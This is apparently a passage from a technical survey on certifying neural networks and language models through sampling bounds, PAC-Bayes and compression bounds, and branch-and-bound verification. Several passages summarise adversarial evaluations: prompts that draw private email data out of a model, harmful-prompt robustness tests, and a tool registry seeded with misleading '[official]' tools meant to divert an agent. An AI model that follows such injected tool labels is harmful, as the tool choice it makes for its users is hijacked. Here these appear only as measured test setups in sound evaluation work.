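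For losses that are not pass or fail, other bounds recover some of this accuracy by adapting to the variance. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) compares three bounds on 716 configurations of language-model tasks at strict risk targets. Hoeffding's bound certified 51 configurations. Bernstein's bound, which uses the variance, certified 72, and a newer method based on e-values certified 80.

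Many evaluations report error bars from a normal approximation instead. In simulations with 100 test questions, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that such 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. When a sample has no failures, the usual formula gives an interval of zero width. The paper recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals over Clopper–Pearson intervals, which tend to be wider than necessary. Scholz prefers Clopper–Pearson for accidents and defects because it errs on the safe side. Clopper–Pearson is the better choice for a certificate, since the narrower intervals can contain the true value less often than their stated confidence level.

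### What a clean sample proves

If none of the n inputs fails, the equation reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ = δ, so the bound is

p ≤ 1 − δ^(1/n) ≈ ln(1/δ)/n.

At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is almost exactly 3, which gives the "rule of three": the bound is about 3/n. A clean sample of 10,000 therefore shows that the violation probability is at most about 3 in 10,000. These are the clean samples that other bounds require:

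| Bound on p | 95% confidence | 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 688 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 69,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 6.9 million |

The required number of draws grows as 1/p but only with the logarithm of 1/δ, so tightening the bound takes many more draws than raising the confidence. A set of failing inputs with probability p takes 1/p draws to hit on average, so a much smaller sample will usually miss it. Three million draws is also the minimum that follows from He and colleagues' theorem, so no other rule that uses only passes and failures can work with far fewer.

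The formula doesn't depend on the number of weights or input coordinates, so a larger network doesn't need more runs, though each run takes longer. Covering all 28-by-28 pictures with a grid would take 10^784 tests, whereas 299 random pictures with no violations are enough to bound the violation probability at 1%. Random sampling needs fewer tests because it supports a weaker claim, which doesn't identify where the remaining failures are.

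A network can also satisfy the one-in-a-million bound and still fail the test. If its true violation probability is one in ten million, a sample of three million will contain at least one violation about a quarter of the time. For a 95% chance of a sample with no violations, the true probability must be almost 60 times smaller than the bound.

Large samples are practical for small networks but less so for language models. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) used a million samples for each of 50 harmful prompts, as part of randomized smoothing. The full set of tests took about two weeks on eight H800 GPUs. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) tries to avoid this much computation by extrapolating. It measures how likely each test query is to elicit a behaviour, fits an extreme-value distribution to the largest of these probabilities, and predicts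 the risk at a larger scale of use. Such a forecast can be useful, but it is not a certificate in the sense used here, because it assumes the fitted curve holds beyond the data.

### Percentiles from the largest losses

When a loss has no upper limit, sampling can't bound its expected value, but it can bound a percentile. Let L be the r-th smallest loss among n inputs drawn from D. The claim is that at least a fraction q of inputs drawn from D have a loss of at most L.

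Let t be the true q-quantile, which is the smallest value that the loss stays at or below with probability at least q. The claim is false only if L is below t, which requires at least r of the n sampled losses to be below t. Each one is below t with probability at most q, so

Pr[the claim is false] ≤ Σ (from i = r to n) C(n, i) qⁱ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ.

If L is the largest loss in the sample, then r = n and the sum is qⁿ. For the 99th percentile at 95% confidence, this gives 299 samples. The table gives the same number because a sample with no loss above L is a clean sample with L as the pass mark. The maximum is sensitive to outliers, but a larger sample allows a lower-ranked loss to serve as the bound. With 473 samples, the second largest loss is enough. With 10,000, the 84th largest is enough, which is close to the 100th largest, the plain estimate of the percentile. The derivation requires no assumption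 about the shape of the loss distribution, so it also applies to the error of a circuit.

### Scenario optimisation and simple surrogates

The scenario approach, which comes from control engineering, extends this idea to cases where the sample helps to choose several numbers at once. Suppose one wants the best setting of v adjustable numbers such that a constraint holds for every input in a region. The scenario approach imposes the constraint only at n random inputs. If the problem is convex, then with confidence 1 − δ the solution breaks the constraint on at most a fraction p of inputs, provided that

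n ≥ (2/p)(ln(1/δ) + v).

The number v matters because the solution has been fitted to the sample. In a convex problem, at most v constraints determine the optimum. If one draws n + 1 inputs and leaves out one at random, the solution for the remaining n can violate the omitted constraint only if that constraint is among the v or fewer that determine the optimum for all n + 1. The probability of this is at most v/(n + 1).

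*SAVER* (2024), a toolbox for probabilistic verification of networks, uses the approach with v = 1. The solution to a one-variable problem, such as finding the lowest threshold that no sampled loss exceeds, is the sample maximum, so this is essentially the percentile certificate. The general formula above gives a sample size of 800, while the exact calculation gives 299.

*Towards Practical Robustness Analysis for DNNs based on PAC-Model Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2021) uses more variables to fit a surrogate, a simple function that imitates the network near one input. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that the claim holds for most inputs, with high confidence. The paper's tool, DeepPAC, samples the region, fits a linear function to the difference between a rival label's score and the correct label's score, and finds the smallest margin λ that covers the fitting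 error at every sample. It then computes the linear function's largest value over the region, which always occurs at a corner. If this value plus λ is negative, the network passes.

In their small example, both inputs range from −1 to 1. The surrogate has three coefficients and a margin, so v = 4. For p = 1% and 99.9% confidence, the formula gives 2,182 samples. The fitted function is −22.41 + 2.80x₁ − 9.10x₂, with λ = 9.82. Its largest value is −10.51, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1. Adding λ gives −0.69, so the network passes.

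When every coefficient is fitted, the number of samples needed depends on the input dimension, which is not the case with plain counting. Handwritten digits with 784 pixels and ten labels give about 7,000 variables, and the same p and confidence would require 1.4 million samples. Li and colleagues reduce the number of samples by fixing most coefficients after a rough fit and refining only the most important ones on new samples. If all the coefficients are fixed and only λ has to be set, 1,582 new samples are enough. On two networks that classify ImageNet photographs, DeepPAC used 121,600 samples per picture and took just under half an hour. With ten labels and a radius of 4/255, it passed 30 of 50 pictures for one network and 29 for the other.

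Li and colleagues compared DeepPAC with PROVERO, which tests random points in the region without fitting a surrogate. On 12 digit classifiers, PROVERO mostly certified radii above 100/255, and a standard attack easily found misclassified pictures within those radii. Both results can be correct. Suppose a score changes by the sum of 784 pixel changes, each between −r and r. At a random point, the pixel changes largely cancel and the score typically changes by only about 16r, so random sampling practically never comes near the worst corner, where the score changes by 784r.

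DeepPAC's radii mostly fell between the radii a formal verifier could prove and those at which the attack succeeded, so they were much better estimates of worst-case robustness. Its guarantee is still distributional, because the surrogate may be wrong by more than λ on up to 1% of the region, and the corner may lie in that 1%. The surrogate can also help find failures. Li and colleagues applied DeepPAC to Baidu's image recognition service without access to its weights. After 49,600 samples, the surrogate's worst corner was a real counterexample, a picture of a dandelion that the service labelled "sky".

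### Certifying language models over prompts

Statistical certification of language models starts from a program that generates random prompts, because prompts have no natural equivalent of a small cube around a picture. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for writing such generators. The user describes possible scenarios as a graph, and the program draws random pieces of it and turns them into prompts. To certify safety over a whole conversation, for example, the user makes each node a harmful question and links related questions with edges. A random path through the graph becomes one conversation, which counts as a failure if any reply in it is harmful. The certifier runs independent conversations and computes a Clopper–Pearson interval from the number of failures.

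Most published results show that failures are common. Chaudhary and colleagues found, with 95% confidence, that the small language model Qwen-3 (4B) revealed private email information at least 24% of the time on adversarial prompts. Qwen-VL, which also reads images, gave incorrect or unsafe driving advice at least 90% of the time in scenes with a right turn in the rain.

Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025), in *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, test how well a language model picks software tools from a public registry in which anyone can publish. The registry contains 300 genuine tools, and a search step shortlists ten for each request. In every round, another language model adds five misleading tools, designed in response to the tool chosen in the previous round. Some of these have no function but carry labels such as "[official]". A trial lasts ten rounds and succeeds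 only if the model being tested picks a suitable tool in every round.

From 1,000 trials, Yeon and colleagues certified a success rate of at most about 20% under this kind of distraction. Without the added tools, the four models they tested picked a suitable tool at least 69–75% of the time. Part of this gap comes from requiring ten correct choices in a row. After one round, which is a fairer comparison, the upper bound was 50%. The bound also depends heavily on how the misleading tools are generated. When the generator could not see the model's previous choices, the ten-round bound was 37%.

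A thousand trials are enough to show that a failure is common, but even if none of them fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is still about 0.3%. Smaller samples are also common. *BEAVER* (2025) uses 300 prompts per task, so its tightest possible bound is about 1%.

With language models, chance affects the answer as well as the choice of prompt, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) fixes one prompt and bounds the probability of a harmful answer to it. In one experiment, a budget of 1,000 generated tokens allowed about a dozen answers. None was harmful, but the upper end of the 95% interval was still about 26%. *BEAVER* treats the two sources of chance separately. It computes guaranteed bounds on the probability of a bad answer to each prompt, then uses sampling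 only to estimate how many prompts in the distribution are risky.

### What invalidates the certificate

Suppose a developer has 20 candidate networks that all fail slightly more than 0.1% of the time, and tests each on its own 3,000 random inputs. Each network has about a 5% chance of showing no failures, so the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. If the developer publishes only that one, the stated 95% confidence is wrong. Dividing δ by the number of candidates fixes this by keeping the probability of any false certificate below δ. For 20 candidates, this doubles the required sample to about 6,000 inputs per network.

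This correction also allows all the candidates to share one test set. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses it to choose among prompts for a model that screens out malicious inputs. It first computes a corrected bound on each prompt's rate of missed attacks using malicious examples, then evaluates the prompts that pass on harmless examples not used in the first step. The same problem arises when one network has many possible targets. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026), which certifies rules for when a model should decline to answer, warns that choosing a target after seeing which ones were certified would void the guarantee.

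Dividing δ works only for a list of candidates fixed before the test. If a developer retrains a network on its test failures and then tests it on the same inputs, the new network depends on the sample. The same problem arises when a bound is computed from training data, and PAC-Bayes bounds are one way to deal with it.

**Stopping early.** To certify that a network's failure rate is at most 0.1%, a tester could draw 3,000 inputs and stop if none fails. If one fails, the tester could continue to about 4,750 inputs, where a fixed-size test would allow one failure, and then to about 6,300, where it would allow two. For a network that fails just over 0.1% of the time, these extensions raise the chance of a false certificate from 5% to about 9%, and further extensions would raise it more. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends a confidence sequence instead.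 This is a series of intervals that, with probability 1 − δ, all contain the true value, so the tester can stop at any time. A simple version allows an error probability of δ/2 at the first check, δ/4 at the second, and so on, for a total of at most δ. If checks at 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 samples find no failures, the final bound is 0.07%, compared with 0.04% for a single check at 8,000.

Another approach is Bayesian analysis. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) points out that Bayesian conclusions depend only on the data and the prior, not on the reason for stopping. Because they depend on the prior, they don't guarantee a fixed error rate for every possible network. The paper also warns against choosing test items adaptively and against testing models that change during the test. Stopping early may also leave out whole topics if the questions aren't shuffled, and Inspect, a software framework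 for evaluating language models, does not shuffle them by default.

**Dependent samples.** If 10,000 test prompts come from 100 templates with 100 variants each, and all the variants of a template pass or fail together, the sample contains only 100 independent trials. A test with no failures then bounds the violation probability at 3% rather than 0.03%. Yeon and colleagues avoid this error by counting each ten-round sequence as one trial.

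Drawing questions at random from a fixed benchmark gives independent trials, but the resulting claim covers only that benchmark. To extend the claim to a wider population, *CELEUS* (2026) divides δ into two parts, one for the error from running only some of the benchmark and one for the error from treating the benchmark as a sample of that population. This works only if the benchmark is a random sample of the population, and few benchmarks are.

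The confidence 1 − δ accounts for an unlucky sample from D, but not for a D that differs from the inputs the network receives in deployment. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) sets thresholds for how confident a model must be before it answers without help, aiming for at most 20% wrong answers. With thresholds set on ARC (science questions), all five models exceeded that limit on TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) by 1 to 31 percentage points.

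### What the checker has to trust

A sampling certificate comes with a list of inputs, outputs and verdicts. A checker can rerun the network and recount the failures, but can't tell from the list how the inputs were chosen. If a network fails 0.1% of the time, its maker can draw 3,000 inputs, throw the sample away if it contains a failure, and try again. Getting a sample with no failures takes about 20 attempts on average. Publishing the seed of the random number generator makes the sample reproducible, but the maker can still try many seeds and publish one that gives no failures.

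The simplest protection is for the checker to draw fresh inputs after the maker has handed over the network. If several parties need to check the same claim, they can use a public seed. The maker first publishes the sampling program, the sample size, and a cryptographic hash of the weights, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the weights do. The seed is then a random number that nobody could have predicted at the time of publication, such as the result of a later lottery draw. Everyone can generate the same inputs from the seed, and the maker could not have selected them or trained on them. Each sample can be used for only one network, because the maker can train the next version on it.

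Even with a public seed, checking a certificate takes about as much computation as making it. A checker could rerun a random 3,000 of the three million inputs behind a one-in-a-million claim, but if the maker had hidden a single failure, this check would miss it 99.9% of the time. If all 3,000 reruns were clean, they would establish a bound of only about 0.1%, which the checker could have obtained from 3,000 fresh samples without the maker's list. To confirm the one-in-a-million bound, the checker must rerun nearly all the inputs or trust the maker's outputs.

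Some distributions can't be regenerated from a seed. If D is the stream of real users' requests, for example, the checker has to trust whoever keeps the logs or collect new requests.

The verdicts also need checking, since a language model often decides what counts as a failure. Yeon and colleagues compared their automated judge with human verdicts on 200 outcomes and found 93% agreement. Correcting the judge's false successes moved their main bounds by at most 0.05. An error of that size hardly matters when the success rate is at most 20%, but it would invalidate a claim about rare failures. If 1% of all outputs are failures that the judge misses, it can return a million clean verdicts even though the violation probability is 1%.

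## PAC-Bayes and compression bounds

A held-out test needs inputs that played no part in training. Training data are usually far more plentiful, but a network's average loss on them is too low an estimate of its loss on new inputs, because training adjusts the weights to reduce that average. A generalization bound adds a penalty to correct for this, which depends on how closely training could have fitted the network to the data. The expected loss on new draws from the same distribution is then at most the training loss plus the penalty, with confidence 1 − δ.

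### Paying for a network's description

Dividing δ among 20 candidates lets a developer pick any of them after the test. The same correction can cover every network that training could possibly produce, because computers store weights with limited precision and the full list of networks exists before anyone sees the data. The shares don't have to be equal. Give each network h a share P(h), with all the shares adding up to at most 1, and apply Hoeffding's bound to h with error probability δP(h). With confidence 1 − δ, all these bounds hold at once, including the one for the network that training ends up choosing:

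μ(h) ≤ m(h) + B·√( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

Here μ(h) is the expected loss, m(h) is the average loss on n independent training examples, and losses lie between 0 and B. P is the prior, which the developer must fix before seeing the data. Training can then use the data in any way.

In the compression version, the prior comes from a code that represents each network as a string of bits, where no string is the beginning of another. A network whose string has L bits gets prior weight P(h) = 2^−L, and the weights in such a code never add up to more than 1. The term ln(1/P(h)) then equals L ln 2, so the penalty grows with the length of the network's description.

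Suppose a network with a million weights mislabels 2% of 50,000 training images. At 95% confidence, the bound on its error depends on how far the developer can compress it:

| Length of description | Penalty (percentage points) | Bound on error |
|---|---|---|
| 32 million bits (32 per weight) | 1,489 | Vacuous |
| 4 million bits (4 per weight) | 527 | Vacuous |
| 100,000 bits | 83 | 85% |
| 10,000 bits | 26 | 28% |
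| 1,000 bits | 8 | 10% |

The bound becomes vacuous when the network's description reaches about 139,000 bits, or slightly under 3 bits per training image. The penalty depends on the length of the description relative to the number of examples, so a large network needs either a very short description or a lot of data to get a non-vacuous bound. A network fixed before the 50,000 images were drawn would have a penalty of only 0.5 percentage points.

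Even short descriptions can loosen a bound too much when data are scarce. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) considers developers who optimise a language model's prompt without changing its weights. A prompt of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 312 bits to describe if every token is equally likely. With 1,000 examples, that adds 33 percentage points to the bound. The paper therefore uses priors that carry more information about which prompts are likely to work.

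### The PAC-Bayes inequality

PAC-Bayes bounds extend this idea from a single network to a probability distribution Q over networks. The classifier they cover is randomized, drawing new weights from Q every time it receives an input. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, use the following version for classification errors. With confidence 1 − δ, for every Q at once,

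kl(m(Q) ‖ μ(Q)) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ) ) / (n − 1).

m(Q) and μ(Q) are the training error and expected error of the randomized classifier. The left side measures how far apart they are, using kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)). KL(Q‖P) is the price of fitting, equal to the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over networks drawn from Q. If Q always picks the same network h, the price is ln(1/P(h)), as in the compression bound.

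With n = 50,000, δ = 5%, a training error of 3% and a KL divergence of 5,000 from the prior to Q, the right side is (5,000 + 13.8)/49,999, or about 0.100. The largest μ(Q) that satisfies the inequality is 17.1%, which is the bound on the expected error.

The KL divergence between Q and the prior can be low even for a network with many weights, if the weights don't need to be precise. Suppose the prior for one weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and training finds a value of 0.5. If Q is a normal distribution centered on 0.5 with standard deviation 0.01, the weight adds 4.2 to the divergence. If the network works equally well with a standard deviation of 0.5, Q can use that instead, and the weight adds only 0.44.

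The proof shows why Q may depend on the data. For a network fixed in advance, the expectation of exp((n − 1)·kl(m‖μ)) over random samples is at most n. Since P is also fixed in advance, the average of this quantity over P also has expectation at most n, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds n/δ with probability at most δ. For any function f and any Q, including one chosen using the data, the average of f over Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average of e^f over P. Setting f = (n − 1)·kl(m‖μ) gives the result, because kl of the averages is at most the average of kl.

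Dziugaite and Roy obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for networks with many more weights than training examples. They trained classifiers with 326,000 to 2.4 million weights to separate handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, using 55,000 training examples. Starting from each trained network, they searched for a wide distribution Q that kept the training error low. They centred the prior on the network's random starting weights. The error bounds ranged from 16% to 22%.

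They also trained a network on random labels, which it could only memorise. It got 0.7% of the training labels and about half of the test labels wrong. For the randomized version of this network, the KL divergence between the posterior and the prior was 201,131, compared with 5,144 for the same architecture trained on true labels, and the bound was vacuous.

### Bounds for language models

A language model's usual loss has no upper limit, so B doesn't exist. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) solves this by mixing the model's predictions with random guessing. If guessing gets a weight of 10% and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the loss on a token can't exceed about 19 bits. Mixing adds at most 0.15 bits to the loss on any token.

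"Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models" applied the compression bound to GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights, treating each document as one example. To keep the model's description short enough, the researchers trained it from scratch by adjusting only a small set of numbers that determined all the changes to its weights. This gave the first non-vacuous bound for a language model, at 12.12 bits per token, where random guessing gives 15.62. The compressed model often wrote ungrammatical text, and its validation loss was 10.53 bits per token. An ordinary GPT-2 reached 4.35, but its longer description gave a vacuous bound of 70.76.

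Later bounds count tokens instead of documents, which makes n much larger. Because tokens in a text aren't independent, these bounds limit a different quantity, which is how badly the model would predict newly drawn next tokens after the contexts already in the sample. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) states that the guarantee does not extend to new contexts. Using 1.2 trillion tokens made it possible to certify LLaMA2 models that had been trained in the ordinary way and then rounded to two bits per weight. The bound was 4.28 bits per token for the 7-billion-weight model but 6.39 for the 70-billion-weight one, because the larger model's longer description raised the bound more than its lower training loss reduced it.

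Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, reduce the penalty by taking into account how much the loss varies between tokens. Let C be the length of the description in nats per training token, where a nat is about 1.44 bits, and let V be the vocabulary size. The bound is

training loss + C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + rounding loss,

where Σ measures the variation in the loss. In their round-number example, a model has 20 training tokens and 3 bits of description per weight. The added terms come to about 1.8 nats, on top of a training loss of about 2 nats. Random guessing gives about 11. With 32 bits per weight, the same formula gives more than 15 nats, which is vacuous.

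The formula was tested on the Pythia models at 4 bits per weight. The largest model, with 12 billion weights, was left out because the rounding did not work properly on it. The bound improved with model size, although its largest terms, C ln V and √(2C), stayed constant because the number of bits per weight was fixed.

A code that describes the training process does not need a fixed number of bits for each weight. In *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026), a "student" network generates many candidate batches of text, and a "teacher" network, which trains on real data, selects one. The selection rule makes the chosen batches follow the teacher's distribution. The student trains on the selected batch, and the process repeats. The code records only which candidate the teacher selected at each step, and anyone with the starting student network and this list of selections can rebuild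 the trained student. Each selection takes few bits to record when the student's distribution is already close to the teacher's.

For models with 20 training tokens per weight, the description takes about one bit per weight, and this figure falls as models grow. Qiu and colleagues computed bounds for models with up to a billion weights. These bounds apply to the student, not the teacher, and were tighter than those from an idealised 4-bit code with no rounding loss. On text split into single characters, with 2 billion training tokens, the bound fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats as models grew from 1.7 million to 247 million weights.

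The main results cover these networks and quantities:

| Source | Network covered | New data covered | Bound | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy | Randomized digit classifiers | Images | 16–22% error | 50% |
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2023 | Compressed GPT-2 small, smoothed | Documents | 12.12 bits per token | 15.62 |
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2024 | LLaMA2-7B at 2 bits per weight, smoothed | Next tokens in sampled contexts | 4.28 bits per token | 14.97 |
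| Qiu and colleagues | Student with 247 million weights, smoothed | Next characters in sampled contexts | 1.99 bits per character | 6.58 |

Other work applies these bounds to later stages of development. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) counts only the compressed size of the change from a pretrained model in the bound's complexity term, since the prior can be based on that model. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) bounds the error of models that grade answers, without setting aside any data.

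### Comparison with a held-out test

A held-out test usually gives a tighter bound than training data does for the same network, and takes less computation. One of Dziugaite and Roy's randomized classifiers had an error of about 3.4% on 10,000 test images, which supports an upper bound of about 4%. The bound from training data was 16.1%, and computing it took 200,000 optimisation steps, followed by 150,000 draws of the weights to measure the training error.

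The difference is larger for language models. If the 4.35-bit loss for ordinary GPT-2 came from 10,000 independent held-out documents, Hoeffding's bound with the 10% smoothing above would put the expected loss on new documents below about 4.7 bits at 95% confidence. The training-data bound is even less practical for rare failures. With a complexity term of 5,000 and no training failures, certifying a failure probability of one in a million would take about 5 billion examples, compared with 3 million for a held-out test.

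A bound computed from training data has an advantage when data are so scarce that setting some aside for testing would harm the network, but it may still be no tighter than a test-set bound. In small synthetic classification problems, *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021) found that PAC-Bayes bounds could be competitive with a Chernoff test-set bound but were looser than the exact binomial test-set bound.

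Some of the tightest PAC-Bayes results also split the data. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) describes digit classifiers with a test error of 2% and a bound of 2.79%. Their developers built the prior on one part of the sample and evaluated the bound on the rest. If Q equals this prior, the KL divergence between them is zero and the second part serves as a held-out test set.

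A test can show that a network has low error on new data. The training-data compression bound also gives a reason, which is that the network's low training loss and short description are enough to guarantee low error. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound was best after about one pass. Training loss kept falling after that, but the description grew faster, as you would expect if the model was memorising.

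Finzi and colleagues point out that their argument doesn't explain why trained models have low complexity. A vacuous bound also doesn't show that a network generalizes badly, because the network may have a shorter description that nobody has found.

To check a compression bound, a reader must confirm that the code was chosen before anyone saw the data, rebuild the network from its description, and measure its training loss. A random subset of the data is enough for measuring the loss. Lotfi and colleagues used 10,000 documents, which took 45 minutes on one GPU instead of three days on eight GPUs for the full dataset.

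Requential coding is harder to check because nobody writes out the description. Finding the right selections would take time that grows exponentially with the disagreement between teacher and student, so Qiu and colleagues calculate only how long the description would be. This is enough for the theorem, which requires only that the description exist. Calculating the length takes about 2.3 times as much computation as ordinary training, and a checker with no description to decode has to repeat that run or trust its records.

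### Could interpretability shorten the description?

The bound can be computed from any description of a network in a code fixed beforehand, so an explanation of how the network works could in principle replace a list of its weights. The explanation would have to be complete enough to run as a program. If it only approximates the network, the bound covers the approximation, and extending it to the original requires a separate bound on the difference in loss between the two.

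*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) bases its penalty on a sparse autoencoder, an interpretability tool that rewrites a model's activations as combinations of a few "features" from a large dictionary. The penalty depends on the number of features active across the dataset, not the number of weights. For GPT-2 small and Gemma-2B, the bound becomes non-vacuous with about 50,000 samples.

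However, this method treats the model and the autoencoder as fixed and evaluates them on held-out data, without describing the model's weights. On held-out data, the original model needs no complexity penalty. With 50,000 samples, for example, choosing 10,000 features from a dictionary of 25,000 would add about 44% of the loss range, while Hoeffding's bound for the fixed model adds 0.5%. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that the simpler bound is tighter and present theirs as a way to connect generalization to the model's internal structure.

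*Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (Eamaz and Soltanalian, 2026) tightens a compression bound by counting the bits needed to describe a network's behaviour instead of its exact weights. If two of three equally likely networks have the same loss on every input, their shared behaviour has a prior probability of 2/3, while each network has 1/3. Describing the behaviour therefore takes one bit less than describing either network. On small four-layer language models, this lowered the bounds by 2–5%, in one case from 0.633 to 0.602 bits per token.

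The savings can be much larger in a single layer. In a version of GPT-2 whose output layer uses only positive and negative signs, Eamaz and Soltanalian found 50,623 signs that could flip in any combination without changing the prediction on any of 23,735 contexts. This is a worst-case claim over a finite set, and it shortens the description used in a bound on average prediction error over those contexts by 50,623 bits. They found these signs by comparing the gaps between output scores with the largest change the flips could cause, and did not use a human-readable explanation of the model.

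## Proved bounds on the probability of failure

A certificate based on random draws leaves a small chance, δ, that an unlucky sample has produced a false claim. When D has an explicit formula, probabilistic verification removes that chance by computing lower and upper bounds on the violation probability that hold with certainty. It takes the tools that prove a property for every input in one region, applies them to many small regions, and uses the formula for D to add up the regions' probabilities.

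### Splitting the input space

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, start with the whole input space as a single undecided piece, a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1. Their algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. Select the undecided pieces that have the most probability under D.
2. Bound the network's output over each piece, using a method such as CROWN.
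3. If every input in a piece violates the property, add the piece's probability to the lower bound. If none does, subtract it from the upper bound.
4. Cut each piece that is still undecided in two along one of the inputs.

The example here is the two-neuron network used earlier to explain formal verification, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Both inputs are uniform between −1 and 1, and any output above 1 is a violation. To keep the number of rounds small, each round cuts every undecided square into four equal squares instead of two halves. An output of exactly 1 has probability zero, so a square counts as decided even if its bound is exactly 1.

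In the first round, CROWN shows that y is at most 1 in both squares with negative x₁, so half the probability is safe. In the other two squares, y ranges from 0 to 2. The second round cuts these into eight squares. The four with x₁ above 0.5 are entirely unsafe, and the other four stay undecided. The third round cuts those four into sixteen, of which eight are safe, two are unsafe and six remain undecided.

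| Round | Proved safe | Proved unsafe | Undecided | Bounds on the violation probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0–100% |
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0–50% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 25–50% |
| 3 | 62.5% | 28.1% | 9.4% | 28.1–37.5% |

The true violation probability is 31.25%. Four of the six undecided squares contain both safe and unsafe inputs, so no verifier could decide them without cutting them again. The other two are entirely safe, but CROWN's upper bound on them is 1.125, which is slightly too high to prove them safe.

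The bounds are valid after every round, so the user can stop as soon as they are tight enough to show whether the property holds. Suppose a hiring network must accept disadvantaged applicants at a rate at least 0.8 times that of advantaged applicants. If the bounds are 40–42% for disadvantaged applicants and 45–48% for advantaged applicants, the ratio is at least 40/48, or about 0.83, and the network passes. Boetius and colleagues use their algorithm to prove fairness properties of this form.

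Unlike a failure count from random samples, the certificate shows where failures can't occur, because each safe piece comes with a worst-case proof. The verdicts don't depend on D, so anyone can reuse them for a different distribution by adding up the pieces' new probabilities. If the inputs in the example shift so that x₁ is always positive, the same squares bound the probability of failure between 56.25% and 75%.

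### Why exact counting is hard

A formal verifier can stop at the first violation it finds, but computing an exact violation probability requires accounting for all of them. The class #P consists of problems that ask how many solutions exist. A problem in #P is #P-complete if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in the class. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) proves that counting a network's violations is #P-complete. The proof reuses the translation from 3-SAT to neural networks in *Reluplex*. The translated network has exactly as many violations as the 3-SAT formula has satisfying assignments, so counting the violations solves the counting version of 3-SAT.

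Anyone who can count the violations can tell whether any exist, so counting is at least as hard as checking for one, and it can be much harder. For example, fast algorithms can find a satisfying assignment for a Boolean formula with two variables per clause, but counting all such assignments is #P-complete. A single failing input proves that a violation exists, but nobody knows a general way to give a short proof of an exact count.

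Random sampling easily estimates a probability to within one percentage point. Estimating the number of violations to within a chosen factor, such as 1.1, is harder because the estimate must distinguish zero violations from one. Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019) show in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* that no fast randomized method can produce such an estimate for all networks unless NP = RP, which most complexity theorists consider unlikely.

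These results concern the hardest cases and, as Boetius and colleagues point out, don't determine which problems are solvable in practice. For methods that split the input space, the number of inputs matters most.

### The cost of each additional input

Once the pieces are small, nearly all the undecided ones lie on the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. With d input variables, this boundary usually has d − 1 dimensions. Halving the sides of the pieces multiplies the number of boundary pieces by about 2^(d−1), while their total probability falls by about half. So each halving of the gap takes about twice as many pieces with two variables, 16 times as many with five, and 256 times as many with nine. For a 784-pixel picture, the factor is about 10^236. The algorithm can use fewer pieces if some variables hardly affect the boundary, since it can avoid cutting along them.

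Boetius and colleagues tested their algorithm on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, which have five inputs, with a uniform D. The table shows their bounds on the violation probability for three of the networks, computed on a desktop without a GPU. It also shows the exact values from an earlier tool, ProVe_SLR, and upper bounds from ε-ProVe, which hold with 99.9% confidence instead of certainty.

| Result | Network 4,3 | Network 4,9 | Network 5,8 |
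|---|---|---|---|
| Proved bounds after 10 seconds | 0.17–2.92% | 0–3.31% | 0.90–4.13% |
| Proved bounds after 1 minute | 0.61–2.26% | 0–1.55% | 1.55–3.10% |
| Proved bounds after 1 hour | 1.12–1.75% | 0.08–0.29% | 1.97–2.57% |
| Exact value (time) | 1.43% (8 h 46 min) | 0.15% (12 h 21 min) | 2.20% (4 h 35 min) |
| ε-ProVe's upper bound (time) | 3.61% (65 s) | 0.73% (20 s) | 4.52% (57 s) |

For five inputs, the rule above predicts that sixty times as much computation will shrink the gap by a factor of about 2.8. Between one minute and one hour, the gap shrank by a factor of about 2.6 on the first and third networks, and by a factor of more than 7 on the second.

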